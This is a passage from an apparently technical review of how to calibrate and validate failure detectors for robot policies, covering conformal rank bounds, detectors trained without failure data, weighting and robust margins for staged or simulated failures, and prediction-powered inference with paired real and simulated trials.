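Luo and colleagues also prove a limit for warning systems that use only a new score's rank among T failures and make no assumption about how those failures are distributed. If such a system's miss rate is at most ε, its false alarm rate is at least 1 − (T + 1)ε. With nine failures, a system that ever stays silent because of a score's rank misses at least one failure in ten. To reduce this to 5%, it has to raise an alarm at random in half of all cases, whether or not anything is wrong. The minimum false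 alarm rate falls to zero at 19 failures, which is also the number the rank rule requires for a 5% bound. They write that slightly more, about 30 failures, is enough in practice.

### Doing without failure data

Other researchers leave failures out of both training and calibration. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* introduces one such detector, FAIL-Detect, and gives two reasons for this approach besides the effort of collecting failures. First, failures may be too diverse to list in advance. On the simple task of putting a square on a peg, a single policy dropped the square early or late, failed to pick it up, or left it tilted on the peg in several ways. Second, a classifier trained on a particular set of failures may not recognise other kinds.

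FAIL-Detect learns what the robot observes during successful demonstrations. In its best-performing version, a neural network learns to transform these observations into random noise with a known distribution. Observations that land far from the centre of that distribution are unusual and get a high failure score. FAIL-Detect then uses successful rollouts to set a threshold that varies over time.

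FIPER, the detector that Römer and colleagues developed, combines two scores. One is high when the robot's observations differ from those in successful rollouts, and the other is high when the policy's proposed actions are widely scattered. FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores exceed their thresholds. Requiring both cannot produce more false alarms than using either score alone, but it misses every failure that either score misses.

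Because their thresholds come from successes, both detectors can bound only false alarms. Römer and colleagues tried three types of threshold, with target false alarm rates from 1% to 10%, and averaged the results over five tasks:

| Threshold | Bound on false alarms | Failures missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band calibrated over the whole rollout | Yes | 28% | 16% |
| Constant | Yes | 41% | 13% |
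| Set separately at each moment | No | 9% | 35% |

The version that caught 91% of failures therefore has no guarantee. The other two have a guarantee for false alarms, but they missed far more failures. Their false alarm rates were also above target, partly because the guarantee covers only successes under the calibration conditions, and most of the test rollouts came from scenes the researchers had altered.

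FAIL-Detect reports the same problem on a physical robot. When the researchers crumpled the towel the robot was supposed to fold and put a spatula next to it, thresholds set on ordinary successes sometimes caused false alarms on nearly every successful rollout. The robot's successes there were often slow or jerky and so had higher scores. Recalibrating on successes from the altered scene helped. A bound on false alarms can thus go wrong in the same way as a bound on misses, but operators will notice it sooner, because successes are common and each false alarm interrupts the robot. A good policy rarely fails, so it could take months to discover that the detector misses too many failures.

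Detectors trained and calibrated without failures still need failures for testing. In 50 ordinary rollouts of the towel task, the robot failed only twice. To get enough failures for the evaluation, the researchers also had a person pull at the towel during the task, and used the crumpled towel and the spatula. Römer and colleagues ran 20 rollouts of each of two physical tasks, and altered the conditions in all of them to cause failures. Both detectors' miss rates on physical robots were therefore measured largely on induced failures, although their thresholds were set without them.

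The concern that a classifier may not generalise applies to how a detector learns its score, so a team could still calibrate on failures afterwards. It could train FAIL-Detect on successes alone and then apply the rank rule to whatever real failures it has. With the two failures from the towel task, the lowest miss rate it could guarantee with a fixed threshold is one in three, which is a weak bound but applies to the real failures the detector is meant to catch.

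### Missing and outdated failures

Supporters of staging can rightly point out that a bound of one in three is of little practical use, and that a team with no real failures cannot bound its miss rate at all. But staged failures don't solve this problem, because even a precise bound calculated from them applies only to staged failures. They can still expose a bad detector. If a detector misses half of the staged drops, the team has good reason to fix it before using the robot. Success on staged drops is weaker evidence, because it bears on real drops only if the two are similar.

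A stronger reply is that real failures go out of date. When a team changes the policy, the tasks or the site, the distribution of real failures changes too, and the construction above applies to the old and new distributions just as it does to Q and P. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, measured the effect of changing the tasks. They calibrated a detector in simulation on 92 to 120 failures and 66 to 90 successes at a time. Their method tests many candidate thresholds and keeps those that, with 90% confidence, satisfy a limit on false alarms and a limit on early misses, which are failures with no alarm by the time the failure begins. If no threshold passes, the method returns none.

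This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs for most of the targets tested. In the remaining runs, both limits held on new rollouts of the tasks used for calibration. On tasks the detector had not seen, the limit on early misses held in 57% to 90% of runs, depending on the target, and the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86%. These percentages are rough because each is based on about ten runs or fewer. The calibration and test failures came from the same simulator, so a gap between simulation and reality cannot explain the drop on unseen tasks. Real failures may also become less useful for calibration when a robot gets new tasks.

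Luo and colleagues answer that a team can collect a new calibration set after each change, because the method needs few unsafe cases. This is realistic for close approaches in traffic, which are common, and for policies that fail often. Podolinsky and colleagues, for example, recorded 254 failures in 399 rollouts on a physical arm. Collecting a new set is much harder for a policy that rarely fails, such as the one that folded towels.

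Staged failures have an advantage when the policy changes, because a team can rerun the new policy in a simulator overnight. But the new sample still differs from real failures. The assumption behind relying on old real failures is also easier to check. A team can look up whether the policy, the tasks or the site have changed, although not how much the change matters. To check whether staged failures are a good substitute, it has to know how real failures score, and it turned to staging because it had so few of them. After a major update, fresh staged failures may well resemble the robot's next real failures more closely than last year's real ones do, but the team would need some of the new real failures to find out.

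## Weighting staged failures or allowing for their difference from real ones

A team may want a guarantee from staged failures even if it accepts that they differ from real ones. If it knows how the two distributions differ, it can weight the staged failures to match the real ones. If it knows only that they differ by at most a certain amount, it can add that amount to the staged miss rate. Knowing either would supply the link between P and Q that the previous section showed to be necessary.

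### Weighting scenes that a tester chose

Importance sampling estimates an average over one distribution using samples from another. Each sample is weighted by the likelihood ratio, which is its probability under the distribution of interest divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. Samples that are too common in testing then count for less, and those that are too rare count for more.

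DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains how to use this in safety testing. The tester looks for conditions in which the system is likely to fail, tests them more often than they occur, and corrects the result with weights. A share α of the tests comes from this targeted distribution and the rest from the nominal distribution, which describes ordinary operation. If scene s has probability n(s) in ordinary operation and h(s) under the targeted distribution, its weight is

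w(s) = n(s) / [α h(s) + (1 − α) n(s)].

The denominator is at least (1 − α) n(s), so no weight exceeds 1/(1 − α). Without such a limit, a few samples with huge weights could dominate the estimate.

DNV wants to know how often a system fails, but the same weights also work for a detector's miss rate. Suppose 5% of a robot's ordinary scenes have a cluttered table. A team runs 1,000 attempts on the physical robot, half in deliberately cluttered scenes and half in scenes from ordinary operation. About 525 of the scenes are then cluttered, and each of these gets a weight of 0.05/0.525, or about 0.095. Each uncluttered scene gets a weight of 0.95/0.475, or 2.

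| Scene | Attempts | Failures | Missed | Weighted failures | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered | 525 | 210 | 21 | 20 | 2 |
| Uncluttered | 475 | 19 | 9 | 38 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 229 | 30 | 58 | 20 |

The unweighted miss rate is 30/229, or 13%. The weighted rate is higher, at 20/58, or 34%, because most ordinary failures happen without clutter and the detector misses nearly half of those. The team can calculate the weights exactly without knowing in advance how often clutter makes the robot fail, because it chose the share of targeted tests and knows how common clutter is. It still relies on the earlier argument from physics that deliberate clutter affects a rollout the same way as accidental clutter.

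Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended conformal calibration to weighted data. The ordinary rank rule gives the new rollout and each of the n calibration rollouts an equal share of 1/(n + 1). In the weighted version, their shares are proportional to their likelihood ratios. Applied to failures, it works as follows:

1. Add up the weights of the calibration failures and of the new rollout's scene, and divide each weight by the total.
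2. For each calibration score, add the new rollout's share to the shares of all failures with lower scores.
3. Set the threshold at the highest calibration score for which this sum is at most ε.

With equal weights, this is the ordinary rank rule. In the example, a new uncluttered scene has a weight of 2 out of a total of 60, which uses 3.3 of the 5 percentage points allowed at ε = 5%. The remaining 1.7 points allow ten cluttered failures below the threshold, but not one uncluttered failure.

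Tibshirani and colleagues tested their method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, after resampling the test data to favour certain conditions. They wanted intervals that contained the true value 90% of the time. Over 5,000 trials, ordinary conformal intervals contained it 82.2% of the time on average, and weighted intervals with the correct likelihood ratio 90.8%.

The weighted results varied more between trials, because uneven weights reduce the effective sample size. Tibshirani and colleagues cite a common rule of thumb that estimates this size as (Σw)²/Σw². By this rule, the 229 failures in the robot example carry about as much information as 43 equally weighted ones. The robot would have failed about 58 times in 1,000 ordinary attempts, so the team collected four times as many failures but ended up with less information, because it had targeted the wrong scenes. *Sharp training-conditional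 coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the likelihood ratio is about 21 in one region and about 0.99 everywhere else. Under a guarantee that scales with the largest weight, that calibration set counts as if it were 21 times smaller, although most of the data need almost no correction.

Well-targeted tests do better, though the gain can be small. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) develops the method that DNV describes and tries it on a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights. With a million samples, 15% of them targeted, the method gave an upper bound of 1.38% on the probability of failure. Ordinary sampling gave a bound of 1.43%, and the true value was about 1.37%.

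### What weights cannot correct

Nobody knows the likelihood ratio between a simulator and the physical world. To weight a simulated failure, a tester would have to divide the probability of the entire rollout on the physical robot, including camera images and contact forces, by its probability in the simulator. The tester can specify how often a scene occurs, but not how likely a physical robot is to produce a given sequence of images.

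Tibshirani and colleagues note that a large set of unlabelled data can be enough to estimate the ratio. This may work for scenes, since a team can photograph its workplace for a month and count how often the table is cluttered. But the team would need many real failures to estimate the ratio for failed rollouts. A common technique is to train a classifier to distinguish the two sets and convert its probabilities into ratios. However, if the classifier can always tell a rendered image from a photograph, every simulated failure gets a weight of zero, which leaves no data to calibrate on.

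Weighting also requires that every kind of failure that can occur in use can occur in the staged set. Suppose 10% of real failures happen in conditions that the team never stages, such as after a motor has overheated. The staged set contains no examples of these failures to weight, so the weighted estimate describes only the other 90%. If that estimate is a 2% miss rate, the true miss rate is 1.8% if the detector catches all the unstaged failures and 11.8% if it misses them all.

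DNV's mixture reduces this risk by continuing to draw some tests from ordinary operation. In the drone experiment, some failures fell outside the region that Dietrich and colleagues had identified as prone to failure, but the nominal samples could still reach them. Sampling from ordinary operation helps only with conditions that the nominal distribution includes. If a team's list of lighting conditions omits low evening sun, neither part of the mixture will include it. DNV therefore states that its guarantee holds only if the nominal distribution is appropriate and the simulator or test setup reflects the real system well enough.

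### Adding a margin to the miss rate

When the likelihood ratio is unknown, a bound on the difference between the distributions may still be enough. As t rises, the real miss rate M_P(t) traces the cumulative distribution of real failure scores, and M_Q(t) does the same for staged ones. Let D be the largest gap between these two curves at any threshold. Then, for every t,

M_P(t) ≤ M_Q(t) + D.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. "The score is below t" is one such event, so D is at most the total variation distance between the score distributions. Every event about scores is also an event about rollouts, so the distance between the distributions of entire rollouts is at least as large.

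If the detector misses 2% of staged failures and D is 0.10, it may miss up to 12% of real ones. This limit cannot be lowered without further assumptions, because the real failures could match the staged ones except for 10%, where failures the detector always misses replace ones it would have caught.

If D is 0.03, the team has to lower the staged miss rate to 2% to guarantee a 5% miss rate, and the rank rule needs 49 staged failures to do that. If D is 0.05 or more, no number of staged failures can guarantee a 5% miss rate.

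The margin therefore depends on which distance is used. If rendered images always look different from photographs, the total variation distance between simulated and real rollouts is 1, and the margin is 100 percentage points. The scores may still be almost identical, because the rendering may have little effect on a good detector. A team that wants a useful margin should therefore measure the distance between scores instead of between rollouts.

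### Robust conformal methods

Several methods build such a margin into the calibration itself. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, assume an upper limit ρ on an f-divergence, a measure of difference that averages some function f of the likelihood ratio. They prove that the worst case over all distributions within this limit is an ordinary quantile of the calibration scores at a stricter level. For f(r) = ½(r − 1)², which gives the chi-square divergence, their formula implies that a staged miss rate m allows a real miss rate of at most

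m + √(2ρ m(1 − m)).

With ρ = 0.05, a staged miss rate of 2% allows a real miss rate of up to 6.4%, and a staged rate of 0.5% allows up to 2.7%. The margin between the two shrinks as the staged miss rate falls, so enough staged failures can bring the upper limit down to any target above zero. A total variation margin stays the same size however well the detector does on staged failures.

This advantage comes from a stronger assumption. The chi-square divergence, like every divergence that Cauchois and colleagues allow, is infinite if any share of real failures comes from conditions with zero probability under staging. A finite ρ therefore assumes that the overheated motor never occurs. A total variation distance of 0.10 allows up to 10% of real failures to come from such conditions and weakens the guarantee to account for them.

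Cauchois and colleagues also propose a method for choosing ρ, which they describe as heuristic. They search the calibration data for groups of inputs on which the predictions do worst and make ρ large enough to protect those groups. Applied to staged failures, the method would measure how much those failures differ from one another, which may have little to do with how much they differ from real ones.

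*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) separates changes in the inputs from changes in the outcomes that follow from given inputs, and reports that this is more efficient than treating them together. A robotics team could do something similar by weighting scenes to match their known frequencies and reserving the margin for the simulator's errors within each scene. The margin would also have to cover any error in how often the simulated robot fails in each scene, because that changes the mix of failures.

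Real and staged failures can also share one calibration set. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives each calibration example a weight between 0 and 1 that the user fixes in advance, with higher weights for examples thought to be closer to future cases. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) states that the error rate then exceeds its nominal level by at most a weighted sum of distances, one for each calibration example. Each distance is the total variation distance between the data's distribution before and after that example swaps places with the new case.

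This bound shows how realistic staged failures must be before they help. Suppose a team has n real failures exchangeable with future ones, each with a weight of 1. It adds staged failures with a total weight of W, all at the same distance d. With the threshold at the lowest score in the pooled set, the bound on the miss rate is

(1 + Wd) / (n + 1 + W).

Real failures alone give a bound of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of real failures. Pooling them with staged failures lowers the bound only if d, the staged failures' distance from real ones, is less than 1/(n + 1). With nine real failures, the staged ones help if their distance is below 0.10, and with 19, if it is below 0.05. A team with more real failures therefore needs more realistic staged ones to improve the bound.

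Small physical changes can produce distances larger than these. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that predicts the rest of a trajectory and bounds the probability that the system will violate a formal specification. The method is calibrated on trajectories from one distribution, such as a simulator's, and assumes a limit on how far the deployed system's distribution can differ from it. In one experiment, drones flew between obstacles at a reference speed of 6 in the calibration data and 5.9 in the test data. Zhao and colleagues estimated a total variation distance of up to 0.172 between the two score distributions, using 500 test trajectories and a set of calibration trajectories.

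They chose a tolerated error rate of 20%, so allowing for the distance left 2.8 percentage points for the calibration data. The robust version kept its error rate at about 20% or below. A tolerated rate of 5% would not have worked, because the method gives a trivial answer whenever the distance is at least as large as the tolerated rate.

Both the calibration and test trajectories came from a simulator, and Zhao and colleagues used the test distribution itself to estimate the distance. They say they did this to validate the method, and that in practice the distance is often not known exactly. A team with 500 trajectories from the deployed system could calibrate on those directly.

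### Measuring a simulation gap on hardware

Control engineers have developed ways to measure how far a model departs from a physical robot. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, compared a four-legged robot with a model that treats it as a unicycle, which can only drive forwards and turn. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose N combinations of state and command at random, carry each out on the robot for one time step, and record how far the result is from the model's prediction.
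2. Take the largest of these N differences.
3. Add a random disturbance of up to this size to every step of the simulation, and test the controller there.

N samples give confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N that at most a share ε of single steps has a difference above the largest one recorded. For ε = 5%, 59 samples give 95% confidence. Akella and colleagues report that controllers which passed the simulated test performed about as well on the quadruped and on a platform of small wheeled robots as in simulation, without further tuning.

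The guarantee on the gap covers one step at a time. The unicycle model updates ten times a second, so a ten-second run has 100 steps, and with ε = 5% about five of them could fall outside the measured range. Setting ε at 0.05% keeps the chance of even one such step below 5% and takes about 5,990 samples. This is feasible because single steps are quick to record, but the samples have to be independent and cover the states in which the robot fails.

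In *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), the same three researchers compare entire runs. They use a robustness measure that is positive when the robot meets its objective and increases with the margin. They search for the test condition with the lowest average robustness in simulation and the one with the largest average difference between simulation and hardware. Subtracting that difference from the simulated minimum gives a lower bound on the real robot's lowest average robustness. For example, if the simulated robot keeps at least 12 cm from an obstacle on average and the largest average difference is 5 cm, the real robot keeps at least 7 cm away on average. The proof assumes that these quantities vary smoothly with the test conditions.

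A single number for the gap can be too crude, since a model may be accurate at low speed and poor in sharp turns. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, instead compute a gap that depends on the robot's state and command. They cover the possible states with a grid of sample points, run a simulator with random disturbances many times at each point, and fit a function that bounds the difference between the average result and a mathematical model's prediction. They then design a controller that tolerates a difference of this size.

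Sangeerth and colleagues were motivated by the failure of an earlier method that ignored randomness. When they ran a controller designed that way 1,000 times from the same starting point, the simulated robot collided 44 times. However, they measured no gap on hardware, only the gap between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator, which they assumed closely approximates reality.

All three studies concern the robot's motion. To bound a detector's miss rate, a team would have to measure a gap in failure scores, because a position error of a few centimetres does not determine how a neural network will score the camera images. Suppose each real failure has a simulated counterpart in the same scene that also fails, and the real score is never more than Λ below the simulated one. Any real failure that scores below t − Λ then has a counterpart that scores below t, so

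M_P(t − Λ) ≤ M_Q(t).

Lowering the threshold by Λ compensates for the gap, at the expense of more false alarms rather than more missed failures. But the team has to estimate Λ. If it uses the largest drop in score among 59 pairs, it can be 95% confident that at most 5% of real failures drop by more, and the bound becomes M_Q(t − Λ + Λ) + 5% = M_Q(t) + 5%. The 59 real failures in those pairs would have given a 5% bound by themselves if the team had set the threshold at their lowest score.

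### What it costs to measure the gap

This is a general problem for the position. At a fixed threshold t, the gap is M_P(t) − M_Q(t), the real miss rate minus the staged one. The team can estimate M_Q(t) as precisely as it likes by staging more failures, so any remaining uncertainty about the gap comes from M_P(t). The team therefore can't measure the gap without measuring the real miss rate, which is the quantity it needed the gap to estimate.

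A bound that holds at every threshold at once is more expensive. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result in statistics, states that with n independent real failures, the probability that the observed curve of miss rates is off by more than η at any threshold is at most 2 exp(−2nη²). For η = 0.05 and 95% confidence, this gives

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738.

If the team only needs to avoid underestimating the miss rate, 600 real failures are enough. If it chooses the threshold beforehand, it can certify a miss rate of at most 5% with 59 real failures if the detector misses none, or 93 if it misses one. The comparison is slightly unfair, because 738 failures allow the team to move the threshold later. But they also trace the real curve by themselves, so staged failures add nothing to it.

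Staged failures therefore reduce the number of real failures needed only if the team estimates the gap between the two from other data, such as data from another task or an earlier version of the policy. A laboratory might measure the gap on one robot that fails often and reuse the estimate for policies that rarely fail. This could save a lot of work, but it assumes that the gap is no larger for the new policies.

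One could try to justify that assumption statistically by treating each task as one calibration example. If 19 earlier tasks and the new one were exchangeable, the new gap would exceed all 19 earlier ones with a probability of at most 1 in 20. Measuring all 19 gaps to within 0.05 at every threshold would take about 14,000 real failures. Tasks are also not random draws, since laboratories tend to start with easy ones. In simulated experiments by Podolinsky and colleagues, error limits that held on the calibration tasks often failed on new ones, which gives some reason for caution.

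A borrowed gap is easier to refute than to establish. Suppose a team measures a staged miss rate of 2% and borrows a gap of 10 percentage points, so it expects to miss at most 12% of real failures. If the detector misses four of the first ten real failures, the team has good reason to drop the borrowed gap, because a 12% miss rate would produce four or more misses in ten only about 2% of the time.

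## Correcting simulated results with paired real trials

If a team measures staged and real miss rates on separate sets of failures, its estimate of the gap between them is at least as uncertain as its estimate of the real miss rate. Pairing can reduce this uncertainty. Suppose a robot attempts a task in 400 scenes and a simulator runs the same policy in copies of those scenes. If many of the scenes happen to be difficult, both the real and the simulated robot will fail more often, and much of that increase cancels when the team subtracts one failure rate from the other. The team may then be able to estimate the difference more precisely than the real failure rate.

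### A simulated average plus a correction

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), combines many cheap predictions with a few real measurements. To estimate how often a robot fails, let Y be the real outcome in a scene, 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and let f be the outcome in a simulated copy of that scene. The team has n paired trials with both Y and f, and N further scenes that it runs only in simulation. The estimate is

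(average of f over the N simulated scenes) + (average of Y − f over the n pairs).

If the simulated robot fails in 9% of the N scenes, and the real robot fails 4 percentage points more often than the simulated one in the paired trials, the estimated real failure rate is 13%.

This estimate is unbiased, or correct on average over repeated samples, however poor the simulator is. The simulated average has expected value E[f] and the correction has expected value E[Y] − E[f], so they sum to E[Y]. With a useless simulator in which the robot never fails, f is always 0 and the formula reduces to the ordinary average of the real outcomes.

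The proof has two conditions. The paired scenes and the additional scenes must come from the same distribution, because otherwise the two E[f] terms differ and don't cancel. The team must also finish the simulator before using the paired results. If the team adjusts the friction until the simulator reproduces the 400 real outcomes, the difference between simulated and real results will be small in those pairs but probably larger in new scenes.

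Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on several scientific datasets. In one, they estimated how much of the Amazon rainforest had disappeared between 2000 and 2015, using predictions from satellite images and a smaller number of reliable labels, collected largely through field visits. Averaging the predictions without a correction gave a narrow confidence interval that did not contain the true value. With the correction, they needed 21 reliable labels to show that deforestation had occurred, compared with 35 using the labels alone.

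### When pairing saves real trials

The variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N,

while the real trials alone give Var(Y)/n. Simulated runs are cheap, so N can be large enough to make the second term negligible. Simulation then helps if Y − f varies less than Y. Since

Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2 Cov(Y, f),

the covariance between real and simulated outcomes has to exceed half the variance of the simulated ones.

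A constant simulation error does not harm the corrected estimate. If a robot's score is exactly 0.1 too low in every simulated scene, the real score minus the simulated score, Y − f, does not vary, and the simulator is as useful as a perfect one. But a simulator with exactly the right failure rate can make the estimate worse if the robot fails in the wrong scenes. Suppose the real and simulated robots each fail in 10% of scenes, independently of each other. Then Y − f has twice the variance of Y, and the real trials alone would give a better estimate.

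A tuned version of the method, PPI++, avoids most of this harm by multiplying f by a number λ in both terms. The estimate stays unbiased for any λ chosen in advance. Setting λ to 0 ignores the simulator, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. With unlimited simulation, the variance is

[Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, f) + λ² Var(f)] / n,

which is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, f)/Var(f). Substituting this value gives

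(1 − ρ²) Var(Y)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes ρ² as the fraction of the variance in the real outcomes that the predictions explain. The team needs only 1 − ρ² times as many real trials for the same precision, so a correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of them and a correlation of 0.9 saves 81%.

In practice, the team has to estimate λ from the pairs, which adds some error. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, the tuned version always does worse than real data alone when the correlation is zero, and otherwise does better only if there are enough labelled cases.

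### SureSim

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied prediction-powered inference to robot policies and called their method SureSim. They wanted to know how well a policy picks up objects it was not trained on and puts them on a plate or in a box. They gathered about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items, and rebuilt the scenes in a simulator:

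1. They photographed each object once and used a commercial tool to turn the photograph into a 3D model, which they scaled to the object's real size.
2. They modelled the robot, a Franka Panda arm with a custom gripper, and matched the positions of its base and two cameras to the real set-up.
3. They added the texture of the real table and a 3D scan of the room, and adjusted the lighting until the simulated policy performed as well as possible.
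4. They placed each object where it had been in the real trial and ran the same policy with the same random seed.

A single simulated run is a noisy prediction, because a shift of a few millimetres can decide whether a grasp succeeds. Each prediction was therefore the average score of simulated runs from 20 starting points within a 2 cm square around the real one. A real attempt scored 0 if the robot grasped nothing, 1 if it completed the task, and 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 for partial success.

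They tested two policies. One was a diffusion policy, which produces movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. They trained it only to put a tomato on a plate. The other was π0, fine-tuned on seven objects. In each experiment, they drew 60 pairs at random from their real results, added simulations of up to 700 or 2,100 further objects or scenes, and computed a 90% confidence interval for the average real score. They repeated this 100 times.

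| Policy | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The diffusion policy's average interval width fell from 0.187 to 0.16. Each pair in this experiment combined five physical attempts with one object, so the 60 pairs represent 300 physical attempts.

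The variances suggest that simulation could have saved nearly half of the real trials for the diffusion policy, about twice the actual saving. Part of the shortfall probably comes from how SureSim computes its intervals. They are valid for any number of trials and any distribution of scores within known limits, but the method multiplies each paired difference by (n + N)/n, about 13 here, and has to allow for values across the full range of the multiplied differences.

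The experiment with three starting positions is the most relevant to failure detection. Leaving out the most difficult position raised π0's average real score to 0.98, so the real scores hardly varied, leaving the simulator little to predict. The differences between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores. Simulation may therefore help least with policies this good, which are also the policies for which teams have the fewest real failures.

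Badithela and colleagues also tried control variates, an older technique that other researchers had used to combine simulated and real tests of self-driving cars. For an average, the estimate has the same form as in the tuned version above, but its confidence interval is less reliable. The interval comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the estimate's true variance to limit how often it falls far from its expected value. The control variates method instead uses a variance calculated from the pairs, which can be too low when there are few pairs, making the interval too narrow.

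Badithela and colleagues saw this problem when they used one simulator setting in place of the real world, and again on artificial data with a known average. As they added simulated data, the control variates intervals could contain the true average less often than the stated confidence level. On the artificial data, the intervals were too narrow at lower confidence levels but valid at 99%. In a real application, users could not tell which case applied, so the team left control variates out of the hardware comparison.

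### From policy performance to missed failures

SureSim estimates how well a policy performs, not how many failures a detector misses. A team can't simply replace the performance score with the miss rate, because the miss rate is an average over failures only. The method would need many new scenes sampled from those in which the real robot will fail, and nobody knows which ones those are until the robot runs. Choosing scenes in which the simulated robot fails wouldn't solve this, because the real robot may succeed in some of them and fail in others.

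But the miss rate is a ratio of two averages over all ordinary scenes, and prediction-powered inference can estimate both. For a fixed threshold, let

- A be the probability that a rollout fails without an alarm, and
- B be the probability that a rollout fails.

The miss rate is then A/B. To estimate A, the team also has to run the detector on the simulated camera images. In each simulated rollout, f is 1 if the robot fails and the detector raises no alarm, and 0 otherwise. The detector may raise too many or too few alarms on these images, but the correction removes this error on average.

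In a hypothetical example, a team runs 400 ordinary scenes both on the physical robot and in simulation, then simulates enough additional scenes from the same distribution that their sampling error is negligible.

| | Real robot | Simulated robot | Both, in the same scene | Rate in the large simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed failures | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1.2% |
| All failures | 40 | 36 | 24 | 9.2% |

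The corrected estimates are

A = 1.2% + (6 − 5)/400 = 1.45%

B = 9.2% + (40 − 36)/400 = 10.2%

and the miss rate is 1.45/10.2, or about 14%. The real trials alone give 6/40, or 15%.

Simulation improves precision only slightly. In three scenes only the real robot had a missed failure, and in two only the simulated one did. The difference Y − f is therefore 1 in three pairs, −1 in two and 0 in the other 395. Its variance is 5/400 minus the square of its average, or about 0.0125, and the standard error of A is √(0.0125/400), or 0.56 percentage points. Without simulation, the standard error is √(0.015 × 0.985/400), or 0.61 points. The team would need about 473 real trials to reach 0.56 points without simulation, so the simulator reduced the number of real trials needed by roughly 73.

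When missed failures are rare, the untuned correction helps only if more scenes have a missed failure both in simulation and on the real robot than in simulation alone. This is because the variance of Y − f is roughly the share of scenes with a missed failure in only one of the two, while the variance of Y is roughly the share with a missed failure on the real robot. In the example, three missed failures are shared and two occur only in simulation. If only two were shared and the totals for simulation and the real robot stayed the same, the standard error would be 0.66 points, which is larger than without simulation.

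This test is demanding because the simulated robot has to fail in the same scene as the real one, and the detector has to miss both failures. Badithela and colleagues call it extremely challenging to predict the real outcome from one particular starting point. Their choice of lighting could also make the test harder to pass, because adjusting a simulator until the policy does as well as possible may leave some real failures without a simulated counterpart. The estimate would still be unbiased, but less precise.

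Tuning λ makes the method less fragile. In the example, the correlation between real and simulated missed failures is 0.54, so the best λ is about 0.59 and the standard error falls to 0.51 points. A team could also simulate each scene 20 times and let f be the share of runs that end in a missed failure, as SureSim does with its scores. This averaging leaves the estimate unbiased and should raise the correlation.

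### A confidence interval for the ratio

A team that relies on the detector needs an upper limit on the miss rate as well as an estimate. One valid method is to compute 97.5% confidence intervals for A and B. The chance that either interval is wrong is at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%, so the team can be 95% confident that both are right. Dividing the lower limit of A by the upper limit of B gives the lower limit of the miss rate, and dividing the upper limit of A by the lower limit of B gives the upper limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues used this approach for a different ratio in a study of protein structure.

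In the example, A is between 0.2% and 2.7% and B is between 7.2% and 13.2%, so the miss rate is between 1.5% and 37%. This interval is wider than the one from the real trials alone. Its upper limit comes from dividing the highest plausible A by the lowest plausible B, which rarely occur together because every missed failure counts towards both.

It is better to test each possible miss rate directly. Let U be 1 for a missed failure and 0 otherwise, and let V be 1 for any failure and 0 otherwise. The miss rate equals r exactly when U − rV has an expected value of zero. This gives the following procedure:

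1. Choose a candidate r, such as 10%.
2. Compute U − rV for every real and simulated rollout.
3. Use prediction-powered inference to get a 95% interval for its real average.
4. Keep r if the interval contains zero, and repeat for other candidates.

The true miss rate is retained whenever the interval for that rate is correct, which happens with 95% probability, so the team does not have to split the 5% chance of error between two intervals.

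The result depends on what happened in the scenes where only one world had a missed failure. Suppose that among the three scenes with only a real one, the detector caught a simulated failure in one and the simulated robot succeeded in two. Among the two with only a simulated one, suppose the detector caught a real failure in one and the real robot succeeded in the other. The usual normal approximation then gives these results:

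| Method | Estimated miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Real trials alone | 15% | 3% to 27% |
| Separate intervals for A and B | 14% | 1.5% to 37% |
| Direct test of each r | 14% | 4% to 25% |
| Direct test with λ = 0.55 | 15% | 5% to 24% |

The most precise method shortens the interval by about a sixth, but it requires 400 reconstructed scenes and a simulator that reproduces half of the real missed failures. It is therefore worthwhile mainly for a laboratory that already has the simulator. The normal approximation is rough with so few missed failures. An exact calculation for the real trials alone gives an interval of 6% to 30%. For the corrected estimates, a team could use the finite-sample intervals that SureSim relies on, but these would be wider than the intervals in the table.

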